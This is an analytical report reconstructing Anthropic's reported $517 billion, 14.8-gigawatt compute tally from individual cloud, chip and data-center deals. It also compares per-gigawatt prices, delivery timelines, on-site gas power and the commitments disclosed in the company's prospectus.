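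The CoreWeave contract alone could also account for the gap, if it were worth $12 billion. The companies disclosed no price, but a contract of that size would not be unusual for CoreWeave. According to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026), CoreWeave had announced a $21 billion expansion of its business with Meta one day before the Anthropic deal, and it had more than $66 billion of contracted work.

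The seven large prices are less exact than this calculation assumes. The Information originally reported that Anthropic "plans to spend about $200 billion" on the Google deal, and a 6% error in that figure would be $12 billion. Amazon's price was reported as "more than" $100 billion. Anthropic's prospectus later put the minimum at $110 billion, and the extra $10 billion would have filled most of the gap without any smaller deal.

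### Two sums that don't seem to be in the total

The power count must include the October 2025 TPU deal, because the Amazon and Google deals don't add up to 11 gigawatts without it. But the $517 billion total can't include a separate price for that deal. "Tens of billions of dollars" means at least $20 billion, which would bring the seven large deals to $525 billion. Either the reporters left the price out because it was too vague, or they took the $200 billion to cover both Google deals.

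A payment to Broadcom is also missing. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to pay Broadcom $63 billion by 2027, on top of what it would pay Google. Adding the $63 billion to the seven large deals would give $568 billion.

The $63 billion, though, probably comes from a forecast of Broadcom's revenue, which someone seems to have treated as a promise by Anthropic. Mizuho's analysts had estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, which add up to exactly $63 billion. Some of that revenue would also come from TPUs that Anthropic is already paying for under its Google and Fluidstack deals. The reporters were probably right to leave the $63 billion out.

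### The gigawatts: many ways to reach 14.8

The power total has a firmer starting point than the dollar total, because the summaries give a combined 11 gigawatts for Amazon and Google. That matches 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 from Google's April deal and 1 from its October deal. Microsoft adds 1 more, which leaves 2.8 of the 14.8 gigawatts unexplained.

AMD's 2 gigawatts, SpaceX's 0.3 and Nscale's 0.46 bring the total to 14.76 gigawatts, which rounds to 14.8. This list omits Lambda's 0.35 gigawatts, even though the dollar total includes its $35 billion.

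Parekh's summary of the article also leaves out Lambda's power, which makes the omission more believable. The summary describes the Lambda and Nscale contracts together as covering "at least 460 megawatts", but that is the figure for Nscale alone. Lambda's 350 megawatts would bring the total to about 810. The Lambda figure came from a single anonymous source in a Reuters story, which BIC Magazine reprinted as *Anthropic signs $35B AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center*. The reporters may have accepted the price given for Lambda's contract but not the power figure, or Parekh may have condensed the passage badly.

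Other selections reach 14.8 just as well. All the totals below include the 12 gigawatts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft:

| Other deals counted | Total |
|---|---|
| AMD (2 GW), Lambda, TeraWulf | 14.75 GW |
| AMD (2 GW), SpaceX, Nscale | 14.76 GW |
| AMD (2 GW), Nscale, Volta, Riot | 14.78 GW |
| AMD (2 GW), Nscale, Lambda | 14.81 GW |
| AMD (first gigawatt only), SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, TeraWulf, Volta, Riot | 14.84 GW |
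| AMD (2 GW), SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, TeraWulf, Volta, Riot | 15.84 GW |

Six deals have published power figures below 1 gigawatt. Each can be counted or left out, which gives 64 combinations. With AMD at 2 gigawatts, seven of those combinations produce a total that rounds to 14.8 gigawatts. Matching the power total is therefore weaker evidence that a reconstruction is right than matching the dollar total.

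The version that counts only AMD's first gigawatt has the advantage of including every deal with a stated capacity. The reporters also had a plausible reason to count this way, since AMD gave a start date for the first gigawatt but not the second. But the Wallstreetcn summary lists 2 gigawatts for AMD. If the reporters counted both, they must have left out about 1 gigawatt of other announced capacity, because all the announced capacity adds up to 15.8 gigawatts.

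The second decimal place in these sums isn't very reliable. Anthropic described the October capacity as "well over" a gigawatt. If that meant 1.2 gigawatts, the list with SpaceX and Nscale would come to 14.96 gigawatts. SpaceX's figure of 0.3 gigawatts excludes the servers at its second data center, which probably add another 0.15. Either change alone would mean the list no longer matches the 14.8-gigawatt total.

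### Can one list give both totals?

The list of deals the reporters used must match both totals, which rules out most of the candidates. The seven large deals plus Volta and Akamai match the $517 billion total. Adding AMD and the October TPUs, which have no definite price, brings the capacity to 15.2 gigawatts. Counting only AMD's first gigawatt lowers that to 14.2, so neither version matches the reported 14.8.

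The list comes much closer if it leaves out Lambda's power, as Parekh's wording suggests. It then gives $516.8 billion and 14.89 gigawatts. The power figure would normally round to 14.9, but someone writing "at least" might well round it down to 14.8 to be safe. The exclusions also make sense, because two of the deals are for buildings without chips and CoreWeave published neither a price nor a power figure. This is probably the best reconstruction among the lists that use full announced prices. Its main weakness is that it excludes TeraWulf and Riot, even though the article's tags include them.

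The names in the summaries and tags suggest a different list, which consists of the seven large deals, the October TPUs, AMD, TeraWulf and Riot, but not Volta or Akamai. If the reporters stopped counting rent in 2036 and included only AMD's first gigawatt, this list adds up to $517 billion and 14.70 gigawatts. The October deal is for "well over" a gigawatt, which could easily account for the missing 0.1. This list fits what is known of the article better, but it depends on two unconfirmed guesses about how the reporters counted.

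The public evidence isn't enough to determine which list is right. There are so many optional deals, partial values and rounding choices that some list would probably match both totals, however the reporters calculated them.

### How maximums and double counting affect the totals

Amazon, Microsoft and AMD each stated their capacity as "up to" a maximum. The three maximums add up to 8 gigawatts, more than half of the 14.8. If Anthropic took only half of each, the total would fall to about 10.8 gigawatts without anyone breaking a contract. As of October, only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts were under contract at specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026).

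Some of the figures could also be too low. TechRepublic reported that Google Cloud may provide several gigawatts beyond the 5. Parekh assumes Microsoft's $30 billion buys about a gigawatt, but Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that gigawatt as an addition to the capacity the $30 billion buys. If it is additional, the tally leaves out a few hundred megawatts at Microsoft.

SpaceX's $45 billion is the only large dollar amount that is clearly a maximum. Only about $7.5 billion of it was certain when the companies signed, and counting just that part would lower the $517 billion total to about $480 billion. Amazon's and Microsoft's amounts are minimums. Describing the total as "up to" $517 billion is therefore misleading, because Anthropic could end up paying more for these same deals.

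AMD's chips are the largest cost without a price. The leasing vehicle is paying roughly $35 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPUs, and at a similar price 2 gigawatts of AMD hardware would cost around $70 billion. AMD's racks may cost more or less than Google's, but even at half that price they would add three times as much as Volta and Akamai combined.

Double counting probably affects the totals less than the missing prices do. The clearest risk of it is with Fluidstack, whose five known buildings have 1.43 gigawatts of power for TPUs that Anthropic had probably already ordered in October 2025. Adding those buildings to the list that includes AMD, SpaceX and Nscale would give 16.2 gigawatts, more than the reported 14.8, so the reporters evidently left them out, perhaps because Anthropic never published a power figure for the project.

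The $50 billion for Fluidstack seems to include the TPUs from the October deal, but the reporters apparently left out that deal's price, so the chips are in the dollar total only once.

The TeraWulf and Riot deals are harder to judge. Their buildings can hold 0.59 gigawatts of chips, and Anthropic may fill them with AMD GPUs or with TPUs from the April deal. If it does, a tally that includes both the buildings and the chips counts up to 0.59 gigawatts twice. All the deals together add up to 14.84 gigawatts, but they could represent as little as 14.2 gigawatts of computing capacity.

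The companies may also measure their gigawatts at different points. TeraWulf and Riot give the power available to computing equipment, as Data Center Frontier and Foley & Lardner report. Amazon and Google didn't say where they measure theirs. If Amazon's 5 gigawatts were the power entering its sites and a fifth of it went to cooling and other overhead, only 4 gigawatts would reach the chips. That 1-gigawatt difference would be larger than the combined power of the SpaceX and Nscale deals.

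### What a gigawatt costs per year

Dividing each deal's price by its power and its length in years makes the prices comparable. Nscale, for example, will provide 0.46 gigawatts for six years, or 2.76 gigawatt-years. At $45 billion, each gigawatt-year costs about $16 billion. The figures below assume that all the capacity runs for the whole term, so they understate the price per gigawatt-year of deals whose capacity arrives slowly.

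| Deal | Billions of dollars per gigawatt-year | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 | Cloud service, at the minimum spending |
| TeraWulf | 2.4 | Building only |
| Riot | 2.4 | Building only |
| Google, April 2026 | 8.0 | TPUs, partly as cloud service |
| Volta | 12.5 | Nvidia servers, ready to use |
| Nscale | 16.3 | Nvidia servers, ready to use |
| Lambda | 16.7 | Nvidia servers, ready to use |
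| SpaceX, at 300 MW | 50 | Nvidia servers, available at once |
| SpaceX, at about 450 MW | 33 | Nvidia servers, available at once |

Microsoft and Fluidstack are missing because neither deal has a published term, and AMD because it has no price.

Chips explain most of the spread in price. The Lambda deal shows this because the price of its building is also public. Nvidia leases about 352 megawatts from Hut 8 for $9.8 billion over 15 years, or $1.9 billion per gigawatt-year. Anthropic will pay Lambda nine times that rate for finished servers in the same kind of building on the same campus. Lambda's price also has to cover the chips, electricity, staff, interest and profit. Particle.news describes the Hut 8 lease as triple-net, which means the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

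Nscale's complete West Virginia site, including its own power plant, should cost about $71 billion, of which $47 billion is for chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. If the $71 billion covers the 1.35 gigawatts Nscale originally planned there, Anthropic's 460 megawatts account for about $24 billion of it. Anthropic would pay nearly twice that, $45 billion, over six years. Nscale would have to pay for power, operations and interest out of the difference.

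The price of the Kentucky building looks low only because Anthropic has to pay for the servers separately. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments* put the cost of the buildings and site at $3.5 billion to $4 billion and the cost of the servers at approximately $10 billion. Spread over five years, the servers add $5 billion per gigawatt-year. Including rent, the total is $7.4 billion, close to the $8 billion for Google's TPUs. Electricity and interest would raise it further. So the TeraWulf and Google deals may cost Anthropic about the same per gigawatt-year, though they look very different in the table.

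Amazon's $2 billion is low for a different reason. It is the least Anthropic must spend divided by the most capacity it can get, calculated as if all 5 gigawatts ran from the first day. The actual price is almost certainly several times higher. Google's $8 billion has a milder form of the same problem. It would double to about Nscale's price if the capacity grew steadily from nothing over the five years.

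SpaceX's price works out to $50 billion per gigawatt-year partly because it covers servers at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, while the 300 megawatts given in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) are for Colossus 1 alone. Using an estimated 450 megawatts for both lowers the price to $33 billion, still twice what Anthropic will pay Nscale. The rest of the difference is probably a premium for speed. SpaceX had servers running in May 2026, when Anthropic was limiting its customers' use of Claude, and Nscale's won't arrive until late 2027.

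It is less clear why Volta costs almost a quarter less per megawatt than Nscale, since both contracts run for six years and use Vera Rubin chips. Volta's site in Norway has hydropower, which may be cheaper, and Volta is only months old, so it might accept a lower price to win its first big customer. The two companies could also be measuring their megawatts differently, in which case the real gap is smaller.

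### Why $517 billion divided by 14.8 gigawatts means little

Dividing $517 billion by 14.8 gigawatts gives $34.9 billion per gigawatt. That is 30% below the industry estimate, cited by TechInformed, of about $50 billion to build a gigawatt of AI computing, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic got a discount, because the $50 billion is a one-time cost of construction and equipment, while most of the $517 billion is rent. The $34.9 billion is also almost identical to what the leasing vehicle pays for a gigawatt of TPUs, but this is a coincidence.

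Dividing one total by the other also mixes in deals that count toward only one of them. Taking out Fluidstack's $50 billion, AMD's 2 gigawatts and the October gigawatt raises the average to almost $40 billion per gigawatt. The main deals still vary widely around that average. Amazon's minimum comes to $20 billion per gigawatt over its full term, Google's price to $40 billion, Nscale's to $98 billion and SpaceX's to as much as $150 billion. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda together account for 24% of the money and about 7% of the power.

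Contract length also distorts the average. If Anthropic had signed with Nscale for 12 years at the same annual price, the dollar total would be $45 billion higher and the average would rise to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

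## When will the capacity be running, and how much of it has a site?

Anthropic and its suppliers have published delivery dates for about 2.8 of the 14.8 gigawatts. For another 6 gigawatts they have announced only when deliveries start, and for the remaining 6 they have announced no date. The Better Data Center Project could tie between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites. In late 2026 Anthropic was probably running between 2 and 4 gigawatts, including what it had before October 2025.

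### The delivery dates in one schedule

| Due | Supplier | Power | What the date covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | SpaceX | About 0.45 GW | All of it, by June |
| 2026 | Google, October 2025 deal | Well over 1 GW | All of it, during the year |
| 2026 | Amazon, first part | Nearly 1 GW | All of it, by the end of the year |
| 2027 | Volta | 0.13 GW | All of it, by March |
| 2027 | AMD, first gigawatt | 1 GW | Start only, in the first half |
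| 2027 | Google and Broadcom, April 2026 deal | 5 GW | Start only |
| 2027 or later | Lambda | 0.35 GW | Probable start, second half of 2027 at the earliest |
| 2027 | Nscale | 0.46 GW | First chips, late in the year |
| 2027 to 2028 | TeraWulf, building only | 0.40 GW | Whole campus by early 2028 |
| 2027 to 2028 | Riot, building only | 0.19 GW | Half in December 2027, the rest probably by mid-2028 |
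| No date | Amazon, the rest | About 4 GW | |
| No date | Microsoft | Up to 1 GW | |
| No date | AMD, second gigawatt | Up to 1 GW | |

The 2.8 gigawatts with dates are Google's October deal, the first part of Amazon's, SpaceX at its announced 0.3 gigawatts, and Nscale. Other versions of the reporters' list would change that figure by a few tenths of a gigawatt but would hardly change the 12 gigawatts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD that have only a start date or none.

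A deal's full capacity may arrive years after its start date. Google's 5 gigawatts were announced as capacity over five years, so if they arrive evenly from 2027, only 2 will be running at the end of 2028. Amazon's undated 4 gigawatts may be capacity that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus says Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Capacity ordered in December 2026 would therefore arrive between December 2027 and June 2028.

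### Power for the chips and power for the whole site

A data center needs more power than its chips and servers do, mostly because of cooling. Epoch AI puts the difference at 20% to 50% and uses 1.3 as a typical ratio of total power to computing power. For the Louisiana campus that Hut 8 is building for Anthropic's TPUs, Parekh reports 330 megawatts for the site and 245 for computing, a ratio of 1.35.

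For most of the 14.8 gigawatts, nobody has said whether the figure means power for computing equipment or power for the whole site. If all of it is for computing equipment, the sites will need about 19 gigawatts at the typical ratio of site power to computing power. If all of it is site power, only about 11 gigawatts will reach the chips and servers. The computing power is probably between 11 and 14.8 gigawatts.

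Neither kind of figure gives the electricity a site uses. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### The path from 1.4 to 15 gigawatts

In mid-October 2026, Parekh published yearly figures for Anthropic's capacity: 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. He credits them to Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction.

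The first number matches an estimate in a memo OpenAI sent its investors in April. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and OpenAI at 1.9. OpenAI was arguing that its rival was too small, so it had a reason to guess low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1.4 gigawatts as its starting point but allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9, partly because the figure might be site power. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is low for a company with three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses more Trainium chips and TPUs.

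The path seems to describe capacity in operation rather than under contract. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had signed for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and up to a gigawatt at Microsoft, so a count of contracts would have started well above 1.4 gigawatts.

The announced deals would bring the total to about 3.9 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about 1 gigawatt short of 5. That includes about 2.5 gigawatts due for delivery that year. The total is within the 3 to 4 gigawatts that OpenAI predicted in April, before the SpaceX deal. The missing gigawatt could come from CoreWeave, Microsoft, or the later extensions of the SpaceX deal. The two figures could also be measuring different things, because 3.9 gigawatts of computing equipment would need about 5 gigawatts of site power.

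OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which is also less than the 9.5 gigawatts in Measured AI's path. The number for 2028 looks the most doubtful. Going from 1.4 to 15 gigawatts would require 13.6 gigawatts of new capacity, or 92% of the tally, and the tally counts several deals at their maximum size and includes a Google deal that probably runs to about 2031. Anthropic would need nearly all of the deals to deliver their full capacity early, or a lot of capacity from deals it signed after September. It has kept signing deals. Parekh mentions an unannounced contract with IREN, another former bitcoin miner, and talks to lease up to a gigawatt from Stream Data Centers.

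### What was running in late 2026

The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the power of individual data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. These are the sites where some of Anthropic's capacity was running, plus the Louisiana campus:

| Site | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW in October 2026 | 1,925 MW in March 2028 |
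| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | About 450 MW rented to Anthropic | Extended since, power not announced |
| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf, Fluidstack) | 42 MW in August 2026, with 210 MW expected by the end of October | 378 MW in March 2027 |
| River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8, Fluidstack) | None | 245 MW, starting in the second quarter of 2027 |

The first three add up to between 1.5 and 1.7 gigawatts. This leaves out whatever Anthropic uses in Google's own data centers, at Microsoft and CoreWeave, and at Amazon's other sites, so the real total was higher.

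New Carlisle, the main campus of Project Rainier, was the largest AI data center in the world by computing power draw, according to Epoch AI, but the figure for its size is partly an estimate. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses an interview with the head of Amazon's cloud business to confirm that the first seven buildings, with 398 megawatts, were running in October 2025. Epoch AI inferred the later steps from how finished the buildings looked. For the last 127 megawatts, in buildings 17 and 18, it used a rule of thumb about how long a building takes to start running after it gets a roof. The latest satellite image, from June, showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction there.

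Much of this capacity predates the deals in the tally. New Carlisle already had 626 megawatts at the end of 2025 and grew by about 0.4 gigawatts during 2026. Amazon had promised nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity by the end of the year, so it must have planned to install more than half of that elsewhere. Excluding those 626 megawatts, the three sites were running about 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts that could be part of the 14.8 gigawatts.

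Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $3.75 billion of that would have gone to SpaceX at the original rate, which leaves around $25 billion a year for everything else. At $8 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt a year, the range from the Google deal to Nvidia rentals, that pays for 1.6 to 3.1 gigawatts. Adding SpaceX brings the total to 2.0 to 3.6 gigawatts. The estimate is crude, because some of the spending went on other things and the price Anthropic pays for its older Trainium2 chips isn't public. But it suggests Anthropic was still some way short of 5 gigawatts in the autumn.

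### How much of the capacity has a site

The Better Data Center Project, which studies the environmental effects of data centers, published its count on 16 November 2026. It took the total of about 15 gigawatts from The Information and made a dataset of Anthropic's known data centers and the power plants that serve them. It matched 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, leaving 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts with no identified site.

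Part of this wide range probably comes from the difference between chip power and site power. The project says its emissions estimates vary with cooling needs and how heavily Anthropic uses the servers. But the upper figure is 1.6 times the lower one, more than cooling usually accounts for. The rest may come from campuses, such as Colossus 2, where it isn't clear how much of the space is Anthropic's.

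The low end is easier to reproduce. New Carlisle at its planned size, the five Fluidstack sites, and the sites of Nscale, SpaceX, TeraWulf, Lambda, Riot and Volta total about 5.3 gigawatts. Excluding the part of New Carlisle that was running before 2026 leaves about 4.7 gigawatts, a little under a third of the tally.

A missing site is a worse sign for some deals than for others. Amazon and Google own many data centers and can put Anthropic's chips in any of them without announcing it. AMD is selling chips, so Anthropic has to find space for them. Anthropic has been preparing to do more of this itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* relays a report that the company was discussing at least 10 gigawatts of its own capacity over several years.

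Among the data centers Epoch AI has tracked, those that reached a gigawatt of site power did so 1 to 3.6 years after construction began. At that pace, a gigawatt campus begun in January 2027 would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, so any large site meant to help Anthropic reach 15 gigawatts in 2028 should already be under construction.

### On-site gas power

The Better Data Center Project also found that about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power would come from gas plants at the data centers. It calls this about 25% of the total, which is correct only at the upper end of its range for the total. At the lower end, the share would be 42%.

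Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of this on-site capacity. A simple-cycle plant lets its hot exhaust escape instead of using it to make steam and drive a second turbine, as a combined-cycle plant does, so it burns more gas and pollutes more for each unit of electricity. Developers accept this because the simpler machines are usually quicker to install.

The project estimates that in 2028 gas will supply about 87% of the power for Anthropic's American sites and coal 11%, including power drawn from the grid. These shares are based on the power plants that would run more to meet Anthropic's extra demand. Those are mostly gas and coal plants, since wind and solar farms already produce all they can. Using the average mix of the local grid instead would give a lower share for fossil fuels.

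Anthropic has also bought generators directly, paying $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio company, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, adds that the price includes the engineering and construction work to install them. That is $2 million per megawatt, compared with the roughly $35 million per megawatt that the leasing vehicle pays for TPUs. Taking over another company's place in the queue makes sense if the chips would otherwise sit without power.

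### What could delay the rest

Construction has already run a little late at two sites. TeraWulf planned to power the last building for Anthropic at Lake Mariner by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* forecasts that it will be fully running three months later, based on the pace of the previous building. Epoch AI had forecast that New Carlisle would pass a gigawatt of site power in January 2026, but its later estimates put that in March. Delays of two or three months would barely change the 2028 totals.

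Parekh cites estimates that the Louisiana campus could bring in an extra $1.3 billion for each month it opens early if Anthropic uses all of it to serve customers, compared with about $200 million for leasing the chips. The Information reports that this is why Anthropic is pushing its partners to speed up.

Permits could delay the second half of New Carlisle, buildings 19 to 32, which would add 888 megawatts. The plans for these buildings appear in an air quality permit filed in May 2026. Epoch AI expects them to open in March 2028, a date it calculated by assuming that foundations were visible in May. But it describes the same land as bare in its note on a satellite image from 3 June, so March 2028 may be too early.

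Connecting a large site to the grid can take years. The two Stream sites that Anthropic might lease may avoid some of that wait, because they were meant for hydrogen plants that failed. The other way to avoid the wait is to generate power from gas on site. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that data center developers lack the staff to operate and maintain gas turbines, so they are breaking them and calling power companies for help. The article doesn't link these failures to Anthropic's sites, but it notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns about gas prices and limited pipeline capacity.

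Chips may be the tighter limit. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. If those TPUs use as much power per unit of computing power as the ones at Lake Mariner, the third quarter's shipments need about 1.4 gigawatts. At that rate, supplying the 5 gigawatts in Anthropic's April deal would take Broadcom's entire TPU output for most of a year. Google needs TPUs too, so Anthropic will have to wait longer for its share unless Broadcom keeps expanding production.

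Data centers look less scarce in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses. All are due that year, and most are more than half finished. They suggest that the shortage could move from data centers to chips. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this construction boom, but satellite images of cooling equipment on a roof are strong evidence of construction. Much of the new space will go to Anthropic's competitors.

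Local opposition is harder to assess. An unsigned online summary, *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, reports that the company warned investors about resistance to data center construction, and that its finance chief was asked about delays during pitch meetings. Companies' prospectuses list many risks that never happen, so this isn't evidence that opponents have delayed a site. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues argue that bans on new data centers have less effect than people think. Opposition would be most likely to hurt capacity that still needs a site, because a project that doesn't have its permits yet is much easier to stop than one that is half built.

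## How does the tally compare with what Anthropic told investors?

Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had commitments of $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. The Information had counted up to $517 billion two months earlier. Known deals that Anthropic signed or enlarged after the count explain at most about a third of the difference. Much of the rest seems to come from contracts that the reporters priced differently or didn't know about. A draft of the prospectus contained a total of $518 billion, which is close to the tally only by coincidence.

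The comparison covers money only, because press accounts of the prospectus give no total in gigawatts.

### The $518 billion in the draft prospectus

Anthropic gave the US securities regulator a confidential draft on 1 June, according to Parekh, and later revised it. The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters story of 29 September, which KSL carried. The reporters must have seen a later version, because its list of six partners includes AMD, whose deal dates from 22 July.

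| Supplier | Tally, 6 September | Draft, 29 September | Contract period in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $200 billion | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Broadcom | Not listed separately | About $161.2 billion | Five years |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | At least $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
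| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | Up to $84.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| AMD | No price | More than $20 billion | Not reported |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Not among the six | Not reported |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Not among the six | Not reported |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Not among the six | Not reported |
| Smaller deals | About $12 billion | Not among the six | Not reported |
| Total | Up to $517 billion | $518.2 billion | |

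The six amounts in the draft add up to $518.2 billion, so the total includes no other supplier. But "at least" doesn't fit a sum that includes the maximum amount for SpaceX.

The totals nearly match only because large differences cancel out. The draft lists $498.2 billion for Google and Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, compared with $375 billion in the tally. It also includes $20 billion for AMD, which widens the difference to about $143 billion. The $142 billion that the tally counts for Fluidstack, Nscale, Lambda and the smaller deals offsets nearly all of that.

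The figures would not have matched if Reuters had also listed Nscale and Lambda. In October, Parekh described a draft with the same amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but also up to $86 billion for those two suppliers. Adding that to the six partners' total gives about $604 billion. Parekh may have been describing a newer version, but both companies' deals with Anthropic had been in the news since August.

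The $86 billion figure also makes the tally's prices for Nscale and Lambda more credible. The tally counted $80 billion for the two together, and its figure for Lambda came from anonymous sources.

### Google's minimum and Broadcom's leases

The two lists differ most on Google. The reported price was $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year, while the draft has a minimum of $111.1 billion over a little more than seven years, or about $15 billion a year.

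A minimum can be well below what a customer plans to spend, so both figures could be right. They may also cover different things. A "cloud" commitment in Google's accounts can include TPU hardware, and the prospectus lists Broadcom's equipment leases separately. Google and Broadcom together come to $272.3 billion, which is $72 billion more than the reported price.

Part of Broadcom's $161.2 billion probably belongs to an older deal. Of that total, $125.2 billion is for the five-year lease that Broadcom's notes can help pay for. The remaining $36 billion is almost exactly the cost of the chips in the first leasing vehicle, and those chips seem to belong to the October 2025 order. Without those chips, the Google and Broadcom amounts total $236.3 billion, 18% above the reported $200 billion. If so, The Information's source was roughly right about the size of the April deal, but not all of the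 money would be owed to Google.

This is still a guess. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't establish whether the $200 billion and Google's minimum cover the same agreements. Google's minimum might also include ordinary cloud services that Anthropic was already buying.

If the $36 billion is for the leasing vehicle, the draft includes part of Fluidstack's project. The $50 billion that Anthropic announced for that project probably covered the same chips, so the draft would include most of that sum under Broadcom's name and omit only the rent on the buildings.

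The draft mostly confirms the tally for Amazon and Microsoft. Both contracts are slightly larger than the announced commitments, by about $10 billion for Amazon and $1.4 billion for Microsoft.

AMD had announced up to 2 gigawatts without giving a price, and Anthropic's draft puts the capacity at more than $20 billion. At the price the leasing vehicle pays for TPUs, $20 billion would buy a little under 0.6 gigawatts. AMD's racks could be much cheaper, but the amount more likely covers only part of the 2 gigawatts. Either way, the tally's power total includes far more AMD capacity than that amount clearly covers.

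### How much Anthropic owes if it doesn't use the capacity

Anthropic wrote in the draft that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to $413.7 billion, which is 79.8% of the total. So those four companies evidently account for the firm commitments, and SpaceX and AMD account for the rest.

Google's contract has the same terms as Amazon's for spending too little and for leaving early. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except after a default.

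These terms protect the suppliers, but they don't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these terms with Anthropic's customer contracts. Most customers pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It was trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums by offering lower prices.

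The large exception is SpaceX, where the maximum had risen from $45 billion to $84.5 billion by the time of the draft. The Wallstreetcn journalist 龙 noted in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* that most of the enlarged deal could still be cancelled on 90 days' notice. The maximum had reached $120.5 billion when the prospectus became public on 26 October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which it expected in December 2026.

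The enlarged deal gives both companies more certainty than the original did. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August. Under the October terms, notice is possible from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. In May, Musk called the original arrangement a 180-day lease and wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's".

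At the full rate for both agreements, Anthropic would owe SpaceX at most about $25 billion for the eight months from October 2026 through May 2027, roughly a fifth of the $120.5 billion. So neither $45 billion nor $120.5 billion is a good measure of what Anthropic had to pay SpaceX.

Anthropic pays extra for this flexibility. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic gave this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter, along with $2 billion of charges for matching donations. At the original rate, SpaceX's rent would have been $3.75 billion of the $5 billion. This supports the view that SpaceX's high price per gigawatt is mainly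 a premium for getting servers immediately.

### What the public filing added

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. On the cover, Anthropic warns that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the regulator has not judged its accuracy. The figures are still better evidence than a count based on press reports, because Anthropic knows its own contracts and investors can sue over false statements.

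Global Data Center Hub found four large amounts in the filing:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments on 30 June 2026 |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June that had not yet begun |
| About $245 billion | Further minimum obligations from new or amended agreements after 30 June |
| $125 billion to $150 billion | TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic kept out of its table of commitments |

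Nearly all the purchase commitments are with the three big cloud companies. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the draft come to $252.5 billion, which leaves about $13 billion for everyone else. That is too little to include the full $45 billion for SpaceX, so Anthropic must have counted only what it was bound to pay.

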